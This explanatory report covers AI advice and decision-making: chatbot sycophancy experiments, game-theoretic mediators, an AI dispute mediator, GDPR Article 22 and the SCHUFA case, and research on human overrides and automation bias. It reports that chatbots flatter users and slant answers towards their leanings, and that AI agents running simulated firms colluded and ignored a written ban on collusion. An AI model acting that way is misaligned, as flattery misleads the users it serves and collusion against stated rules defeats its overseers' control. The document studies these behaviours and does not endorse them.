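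### Slanted advice that narrows disagreement

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, which means they flatter users and slant their answers towards what the user already thinks. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a chatbot like this brought people with opposite views closer together, although it might be expected to push them further apart.

The experiment had 1,510 participants and 30 tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a fund, giving money to a stranger, and estimating a tax bill. Each participant did ten tasks and began each one by saying which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide at once, chat for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

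The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since about 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned towards a high answer came down by 0.11 standard deviations after the chat, and people who leaned towards a low one came up by 0.10. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, so the chat closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% of them expected the gap to widen. (The survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have influenced them.)

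The true effect may be smaller. Three of the tasks offered only two options. People who had already chosen one could only move towards the other, so mere wavering looked like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with people's stated certainty, the overall estimate fell from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations.

They propose that users expect the slant and correct for it. Suppose someone is used to chatbots that offer six arguments in favour of a user's leaning for every four against. If a chatbot offers five on each side, the user takes this as evidence against the leaning and moves away from it, even though the chatbot never openly disagreed. A lender who knows that a program adds $50,000 to every figure makes the same kind of correction by subtracting it. On this account, sycophancy distorts decisions only when there is more of it than users expect.

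Some of the results fit this account. People hardly converged when they used the chatbot with the more flattering instructions, which favoured the user's leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised, though they ended up no further apart than they would have been without a chat. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they knew what to expect, but they might instead be better at getting useful answers out of a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer, so it was conveying some useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann describe their evidence on mechanisms as exploratory. They also warn that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflicts, where people's identity is at stake.

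Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the tasks' standard opening messages to 102 other models and found that about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

If the result carried over to an organisation, two managers whose views started one standard deviation apart would still differ by about 0.8 standard deviations after consulting the same chatbot, and someone would still have to decide between them.

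### A client with a second opinion

An adviser may also have to compete with the client's own chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who wants the client's final decision to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or something that serves the adviser's own purposes. The client consults a personal AI with probability p. The adviser can predict what the AI will recommend, but must give advice without knowing whether the client will consult it.

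Suppose a financial adviser thinks a client should hold 60% of her savings in shares, and knows that the client's chatbot would suggest 40%. The client has no view of her own, so she follows the adviser's recommendation if that is all she hears, and averages the two if she also asks the chatbot. An adviser who knows that she never asks the chatbot will recommend 60%. One who knows that she always asks will recommend 80%, so that averaging it with the chatbot's 40% still leads her to hold the 60% the adviser wants.

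The problem arises in between, because the same recommendation has to work for both cases. The table shows the adviser's best choice in this example. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

| Chance that she asks the chatbot | Adviser recommends | Her choice if she doesn't ask | Her choice if she asks | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | – | 0 |
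| 50% | 64% | 64% | 52% | 6.3 |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 74% | 74% | 57% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 80% | – | 60% | 0 |

In general, the adviser's smallest possible loss is the squared gap between the target and the chatbot's recommendation, multiplied by

p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p],

where t is the chatbot's weight relative to that of the adviser and the client's own view combined. In the example t is 1. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the client never asks and when she always does, which is why the loss rises and then falls. It peaks when p is 1 − 1/(t + 2), so the worst point always comes after more than half of clients have started to ask. Greater trust in the chatbot raises the loss at every stage in between.

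The loss comes from not knowing whether the client has asked, so an adviser who could find out would avoid it. Exaggerating instead harms the few clients who rely on the adviser alone. At 90%, they end up with 74% of their savings in shares, although the adviser thinks 60% is right for them. In the model, clients also take the recommendation at face value. If real clients correct for slant, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may have done, they would learn to discount the exaggeration too.

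The loss falls back to zero only if the adviser can predict the chatbot exactly. That seems unlikely. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same pension question 100 times, its most common answer came up only 16 times. Liu and Sinchaisri show that unpredictability adds to the loss, and that this added loss grows with p. If the chatbot's suggestion varied around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the adviser would typically miss by 5 points even with a client who always asked.

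Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants in a university course. Participants saw ready-made recommendations labelled as coming from a city's own AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When they saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's system, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. When they saw one adviser at a time, the city's system had the most influence on one measure and the human expert on another, so the ranking is weak evidence. Advice that deliberately offset the personal AI's error reduced the average error from 30 to 25, but with so few participants the reduction could be due to chance.

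In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Part of the drop came from failed attempts, but attempts also fell, from 54% of rounds to 42%. The longer codes came later in the game, so some of this may be fatigue. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in these rounds, and three always did. An adviser who knows a client's habits may therefore be able to guess quite well whether she has asked for advice.

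Two user studies in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people follow an AI's prediction less when it appears automatically than when they have asked for it. This could be because people tend to ask when they are unsure and so hold a weaker opinion of their own.

### What a compliance rate can show

An officer who agrees with 98 of a program's 100 recommendations might have reached the same 98 answers alone. In the age-guessing experiment, participants agreed with the AI in 62.5% of cases before they saw its answer. Anyone who looked only at the final decisions would have counted all of those cases as compliance. Kovach and colleagues separated agreement from influence by asking for an estimate beforehand, and Choi and colleagues did so by giving different people different advice.

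Even when an AI's advice does change people's decisions, they may follow it for different reasons. One loan officer may follow the program because she has compared its past recommendations with how the loans turned out, another because he has got used to clicking "accept", and a third because her manager questions every override. All three might comply 95% of the time. If the program got worse, the first would probably notice and comply less, but the second might not notice, and the third might notice and comply anyway. Asking officers for their own view before showing them the recommendation, or not questioning overrides for a month, could help a bank learn which reasons apply.

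The experimental results apply best to people who are free to choose. No participant had a manager who would ask why they hadn't followed the recommendation, or a customer waiting for an answer. People at work could therefore follow AI advice much more often than these participants did, without trusting it more. If a few extra characters can discourage people from looking at advice, having to fill in a form for every override could discourage officers from rejecting it.

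## Can an adviser coordinate several people it cannot command?

A loan officer can judge a program's recommendation on its merits, but when an adviser tells several people what to do at once, each of them must also guess whether the others will follow the advice. If a navigation app sends half its users down a side road, the advice is good for each of them only if the other half stay on the main road. Game theorists call such an adviser a mediator, a third party that recommends actions to several players or, in the stronger form, acts for those who delegate to it. A mediator that only recommends can achieve a surprising amount, but in some situations nobody has a reason to follow its advice.

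### Private advice in a game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can dare (drive on) or yield. If both dare, they crash and each gets 0. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both yield, each gets 6. Each driver wants to dare if the other yields, and to yield if the other dares. If they can't communicate and behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to yield at random two-thirds of the time. They then average 4.67 each and crash one time in nine.

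Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with equal chance, and tells each driver only his own part. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", so he gets 7 by daring and 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. He averages 4 by yielding (6 or 2) and 3.5 by daring (7 or 0). Both drivers therefore obey, they never crash, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

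The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974, and game theorists call it a correlated equilibrium. It assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of actions so that each player does best by following his own recommendation if the others follow theirs. The obedience condition therefore holds for every player at once.

The mediator must tell each driver only that driver's own recommendation. If it announced both, a driver who knew that the other was about to yield would dare and get 7 instead of 6. With public announcements, the drivers could average at most 4.67 each if both did equally well. The mediator can still publish the odds it uses to draw the recommendations.

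The mediator could also recommend that both drivers yield half of the time, and that one dare and the other yield the rest of the time. Each driver would then average 5.25, but a driver told to yield would expect 4.67 whether he obeyed or not. If he valued winning at even slightly more than 7, he would dare. Under the equal-chance scheme, he would obey as long as he valued winning at less than 8. A mediator that is unsure what people want may therefore do better to choose the scheme with the lower average payoff. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026) builds in such a safety margin for a coordinator that suggests landing sites to air taxis without knowing their exact costs, so that its recommendations remain worth following with a stated level of confidence.

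A mediator might also use people's refusals to learn what they want. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies a mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs and observes what they do after each recommendation. A coordinator whose orders everyone had to obey would not get that information.

### When nobody should listen

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. Suppose two lenders could share their records of bad borrowers. Each benefits from seeing the other's records but would rather keep its own private. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies*, each lender gets 4 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 6.

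A lender does better by withholding its records whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the other shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other withholds. So if the lenders deal only once, neither should follow a recommendation to share. The mediator in Chicken succeeded by keeping each driver unsure of what the other would do, but that doesn't help here because withholding is the better choice either way.

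Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators that can act for people who agree to let them. The lenders' mediator would announce that it will share both lenders' records if both delegate to it, but will withhold a lender's records if only that lender delegates. The table shows what the first lender gets.

| First lender's choice | Other shares | Other withholds | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
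| Share | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 6 | 1 | 4 |

A lender never does worse by delegating than by withholding, and it gets 3 more by delegating if the other lender also delegates. It can therefore delegate without trusting the other lender. Once both have delegated, neither wants to leave, because leaving would give it 1 or 0 instead of 4.

The mediator has to withhold a delegating lender's records if the other lender stays out. Otherwise, the lender that stayed out could get 6 and leave the other with 0. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when they trained software mediators alongside software agents. When they trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to join, in some cases to exploit those that had. Training the mediator to account for the agents' incentives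 as well addressed this.

The mediator helps by taking actions that bind the lenders. It has no private information about borrowers, and it doesn't pay or fine anyone. But once a lender has delegated to the mediator, that lender can't withhold its records while the other lender sends its own. If the mediator could only advise, each lender could promise to share and then withhold. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) makes the same distinction between weak mediators, whose suggestions players can use however they like, and strong mediators, which players must either use or opt out of.

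The lenders give up control voluntarily and for one decision, so this is a limited kind of authority. In longer games, Ivanov and colleagues let agands hand over control for several steps at a time, and found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power. They also report Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that in symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable, there is always a mediator that can achieve the highest total payoff while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

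In the lenders' case, the mediator only needs to know who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that the Prisoner's Dilemma is essentially the only game where a mediator with so little information can create an arrangement that no group of players would have a reason to abandon, whatever everyone else did. In other games, the mediator must also see what the players who stay out are doing. Even then, it can't generally succeed in some common settings, such as scheduling jobs on shared machines. A good mediator also doesn't guarantee a good result. If each lender expects the other to withhold, neither has anything to gain by delegating, so both may stay out.

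### Recommended play in the laboratory

A correlated equilibrium gives people a reason to follow recommendations only if they expect others to follow theirs. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with 192 people, mostly undergraduates, who played Chicken for money against changing opponents. If both players dared, each received 0. If only one dared, that player received 9 and the other received 3. If both yielded, each received 7. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Duffy and Feltovich told players the probabilities behind the recommendations and that they were free to ignore the recommendations.

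Each player saw one of four schemes. The first was the equal-chance scheme described above. The second used a coin toss to decide who should dare and who should yield. The third did the same in four-fifths of rounds, but in the rest it recommended that both players dare, which would make them crash. The fourth recommended that both yield in four-fifths of rounds. The "by chance" column shows how often choices would have matched the recommendations if players had ignored them and played the random equilibrium.

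| Scheme | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matches by chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Some crashes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Mostly yield | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| No recommendations | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The "mostly yield" scheme would have made everyone best off, but it isn't a correlated equilibrium. If the other player obeyed, a player told to yield could expect 6.56 by obeying and 8 by daring. People more or less ignored the scheme, following only 51% of its recommendations in the last five rounds. This suggests that the players who followed the better schemes weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

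The scheme with crashes meets the obedience condition. If the other player obeys, someone who hears "dare" averages 6 by obeying and 5.67 by yielding, and someone who hears "yield" gets 3 by obeying and 0 by daring. Yet people followed the scheme little more often than chance. Had everyone obeyed, they would have averaged less than the 5.4 they get from the random equilibrium without an adviser, so players had little reason to expect others to obey. The right to ignore a mediator can therefore protect a group from a harmful scheme, even when no member would gain by abandoning it alone.

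Even the good schemes did little to raise people's earnings. The equal-chance scheme raised the average payoff by about 0.06 points, when it could have raised it by almost a full point, and the payoff differences among the four schemes could easily be due to chance. One reason is that both players in a pair had to follow the scheme to coordinate. Each player followed the equal-chance scheme 73% of the time, but both members of a pair did so only 53% of the time.

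Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, had earlier tried a good scheme in a similar game. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed about 80% of its recommendations. To find out why they didn't follow the rest, Cason and Sharma had some people play against robots that always obeyed. These people followed the scheme well enough to produce the correlated equilibrium, even when another person received the robot's earnings. So people seem to have ignored some recommendations because they were unsure what others would do, not because they disliked how the scheme divided the money. An order from someone with authority can remove some of this doubt, because each person knows that the others have to obey it too.

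In a larger online experiment, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) gave 2,600 people recommendations that revealed only part of what was known, to try to make the group as a whole better off. The group did no better than when everyone received all the information, because people didn't follow the recommendations often enough. They followed them even less often when their own interests conflicted with the group's.

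### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

These mediators only drew recommendations at random with fixed odds, whereas a language model can talk to people and suggest deals they hadn't thought of. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a language model as a mediator in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer said it was the wrong jersey and wanted a refund, the seller said the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The 164 sellers were people, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each dispute had either no mediator, a human mediator recruited online, or an AI mediator based on GPT-5. The mediators could see what each side cared about most, but they couldn't impose anything.

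The AI suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. After the AI spoke, the average score for negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators had no detectable effect. Another language model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. There was weaker evidence that the AI helped the two sides find better deals when their priorities differed.

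But 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with someone walking away, which left both sides with nothing, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Compared with having no mediator, the AI's effect could plausibly range from preventing a quarter of all disputes from collapsing to causing another tenth to collapse. The human mediators were untrained, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional. An arbitrator with the right to decide would have settled every dispute, though perhaps on terms that neither side liked.

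### What can stand in for authority

If the two lenders expect to deal with each other again, they may not need a mediator that acts for them. Suppose that after each exchange there is an 80% chance of another, so they can expect five in all. An adviser recommends that each share its records until the other withholds, and never share again after that. If both follow this advice, each can expect 5 × 4 = 20. A lender that instead withholds at once gets 6, and then 1 in each of the four further exchanges it can expect, for a total of 10. A lender does at least as well by following the advice whenever the chance of another exchange is at least 40%. This incentive disappears if both lenders know which exchange will be the last. Neither then has a reason to share in that exchange, so neither has a reason to share in the one before, and so on back to the first.

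A contract can work even for a single exchange. Suppose the lenders agree that if only one shares, the other must pay it 3. Withholding from a lender that shares then brings 3 instead of 6, less than the 4 from sharing. Sharing with a lender that withholds brings 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from withholding. Each lender now does better by sharing, whatever the other does. But somebody has to be able to collect the payment, so the contract relies on the authority of a court or whoever holds a deposit.

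Lenders could also use software to commit themselves without a third party. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a 2004 proposal by Tennenholtz in which each player hands the decision to a program that can read the other players' programs. Each lender might submit a program that shares its records if the other lender's program is identical and withholds them otherwise. This works only if the programs control the records and neither lender can swap its program at the last moment.

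*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements among AI agents. Six language models from 2024 and 2025 played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. For mediators and contracts, the models wrote proposals and voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

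| Arrangement | All six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' full histories | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own past moves only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator that acts for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

All of these arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation, subject to some technical conditions on what players know about each other's histories, but they differed a lot in practice. Results also varied between games, so the gap between repeated play and mediation may not be reliable. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test a mediator that only recommends, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents like these would in theory have no reason to follow its advice.

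Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Weaker models limited the acting mediator's success because they didn't always delegate when they should have. Sometimes GPT-4o worked out which choice was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". More capable models would probably make better use of a mediator, as the simulation also suggests.

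Cooperation among the players can harm everyone else. A mediator that helped two lenders share records could also help them keep interest rates high. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop AI agents from colluding in a simulated market where each agent ran a firm and chose how much to produce. With no intervention, the agents colluded severely in 50% of runs. A written ban in their instructions made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs when the researchers added software that watched the market for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list, without changing the agents' decisions directly. The agents also received more information about the rules under this system, so the penalties may not account for the whole drop. Still, the written ban was worded as a command, and without enforcement the agents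 treated it much like advice that was unprofitable to follow.

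## When does the advice become the decision?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. It doesn't restrict advice, so courts and regulators have had to work out when advice counts as a decision. The leading case started with a refused loan in Germany.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and sends the scores to businesses such as banks. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

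SCHUFA told her her score was 85.96% and described its methods in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. It was right by Hobbes's test, since no lender was obliged to follow the score.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, lost, and went to court. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to.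 Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had generally assumed Article 22 did not apply if a person took the final step, as a bank employee did here. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court in effect attached legal duties to real authority, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

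The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained that information from SCHUFA, which would have had no duty to provide it, or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA can produce scores that lenders use in this way only if one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provides one. In a later case, decided in February 2025, the Court also limited the trade-secret defence. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers some of this secret must submit its claim to a regulator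 or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but a lender that refused two-thirds of low scorers would be harder to classify. The legal scholar Nathan Genicot notes in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score can be a decision at one bank and mere information at another. This is a problem for SCHUFA, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a client will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit scores as decisions, and notes that American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are used.

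The test also has the same problem as compliance rates. A bank that refuses nearly every low scorer may be basing its decisions on the applicants' pay slips rather than on their scores.

The Court's argument about a gap applies less well when a lender runs its own program, because the lender both makes the decision and can find out how the program works. Whether the program's advice has become the decision then depends largely on what the loan officer does before signing.

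### What counts as human involvement

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies to a lender whose officer approves every recommendation without looking at the case.

Regulators have an easier job when no person reviews a system's decisions. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically suspending drivers who were flagged by its systems for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful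 automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair told Xinhua that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed the fine.

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026. Rijo reports that British organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The new text defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so the question about token reviewers remains. The answer matters less now, because an organisation that fails the test usually has to add safeguards rather than stop.

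The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 as well. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments also resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May would also let a company automate a decision under this exception even if a person could have made it.

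None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on a negotiating position for the whole package in October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. If the wording from May survives, lenders will find it easier to argue that a fully automated refusal is lawful. A refused applicant could still demand that a person review the case, but the review would come after the decision and only on request.

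The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to show that the oversight improves decisions.

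These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved the resulting changes to the Act in June.

American states differ on when advice becomes the decision. California's rules, which apply from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lender can therefore avoid these rules by employing a reviewer who meets all three conditions.

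Colorado's test is instead how much the system influences the decision. Its 2024 act covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision such as a loan, even if a person made that decision. The state replaced the act in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law covering systems that materially influence such decisions. Under this approach, as under the SCHUFA judgment, the lender and vendor keep their duties even if a loan officer is careful, because the recommendation may still have shaped her decision.

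### When a human check adds accuracy

Laws that require a competent reviewer seem to assume that such a person will improve the decisions. For a yes-or-no choice, a short calculation shows when this is true. Let the AI be right with probability a. The reviewer overrides right advice at rate r and wrong advice at rate w. Overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer when there are only two options, so their joint accuracy is

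a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

Accepting every recommendation gives an accuracy of a. The reviewer therefore helps only if (1 − a)w is greater than ar, which means that

w/r > a/(1 − a).

Suppose a lender's program is right about 90 of 100 loans. The officer catches half of its ten mistakes (w = 0.5), but she also rejects a tenth of its good recommendations (r = 0.1). She corrects five decisions and spoils nine, so 86 of the 100 are right, compared with 90 if she had accepted every recommendation. To improve on the program at this level of accuracy, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and she is only five times as likely. Gans's risk manager did better when he caught half of the AI's mistakes because that example assumed he never rejected good advice.

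The table keeps the officer's skill fixed and changes the program.

| Program's accuracy | w/r she needs to exceed | Joint accuracy if r = 0.1 and w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78% |
| 80% | 4 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 86% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% |

She improves on the program until its accuracy passes 83%. After that she makes the results worse, even though she works exactly as before. An equivalent test, probably easier for a lender to use, is whether more than half of her overrides turn out to be right.

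The lender may be able to keep the officer useful by changing which files she reviews. Suppose the program is right on 90% of loans overall but on only five of every ten to people with irregular incomes. If the officer reviews just those ten files with the same r and w, she corrects 2.5 decisions on average and spoils 0.5. Overall accuracy rises to 92%.

The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but lenders don't. Suppose the program approves 60 loans, of which five will default. The officer blocks three of those five, but she also blocks six of the 55 sound loans, so she makes more mistakes than she corrects. If a default costs $50,000 and a sound loan earns $5,000, she still saves the lender $120,000.

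It also assumes that everyone agrees on what "right" means. A program may be trained only to predict default, while the lender also wants to stay in business in a small town where people remember who helped them. An override for that reason would count as an error. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found a similar conflict among Virginia judges who saw scores for the risk of reoffending. Youth raises the score, but judges tended to treat it as a reason for leniency. Judging their decisions only by reoffending would have mistaken a moral view for bad forecasting. A signature also has purposes other than accuracy, so a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still be needed to commit the lender or to answer for the loan.

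### Overrides in courts, hospitals and offices

Studies of real overrides rarely observe r and w directly. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Researchers have to estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this kind of comparison to study American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. A court that let only its best judges override would make better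 bail decisions, but it would have to identify those judges and explain the policy to the others.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to human judgment. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared bail cases in which the judge saw a risk assessment with cases in which the judge did not. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tools in different places, but neither result necessarily holds in other courts.

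Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that gave hiring managers the results of a job test. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that these recruits made up for their shorter stays by being more productive.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had read the report and the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information, which a loan officer who sees only a program's output cannot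 do.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same image.

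In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The AI marked suspicious areas and helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each scan, but the radiologists decided which women to call back. The trial shows that AI can help radiologists. It doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI, because no group of women was screened by AI alone.

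Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that included all three comparisons. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, as the calculation would suggest. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Where the newer systems are more accurate, it is now harder for reviewers to improve on the AI's advice, unless they have also become better at spotting mistakes.

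### Automation bias and false reassurance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This bias lowers w. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

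Those figures don't fit the formula directly, since the radiologists chose among several categories, but they give a sense of scale. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 20% of its mistakes, she does more harm than good once she rejects more than about 2% of its good advice. Telling people to be careful probably won't solve the problem either. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

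Someone who accepts all of an AI's advice makes decisions exactly as accurate as the AI's own. The harm comes when other people rely on that person to check the advice. Ben Green makes this argument about the public sector in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then make it easier to adopt faulty tools. For example, a welfare agency can answer criticism of its fraud software by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. This reassures the public but protects no one if the caseworker can't spot the software's mistakes.

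Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the tool. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let the software decide.

Oversight does sometimes work, as it did at the Pennsylvania hotline. This weakens the claim that people can't do the job, but it supports Green's request for evidence, because nobody would have known about the hotline staff's skill without measuring it. The European guidelines and California's rules now deny credit for a token review, but their criteria are the reviewer's competence, power and attention. Dratsch's radiologists had all three and still missed most of the errors.

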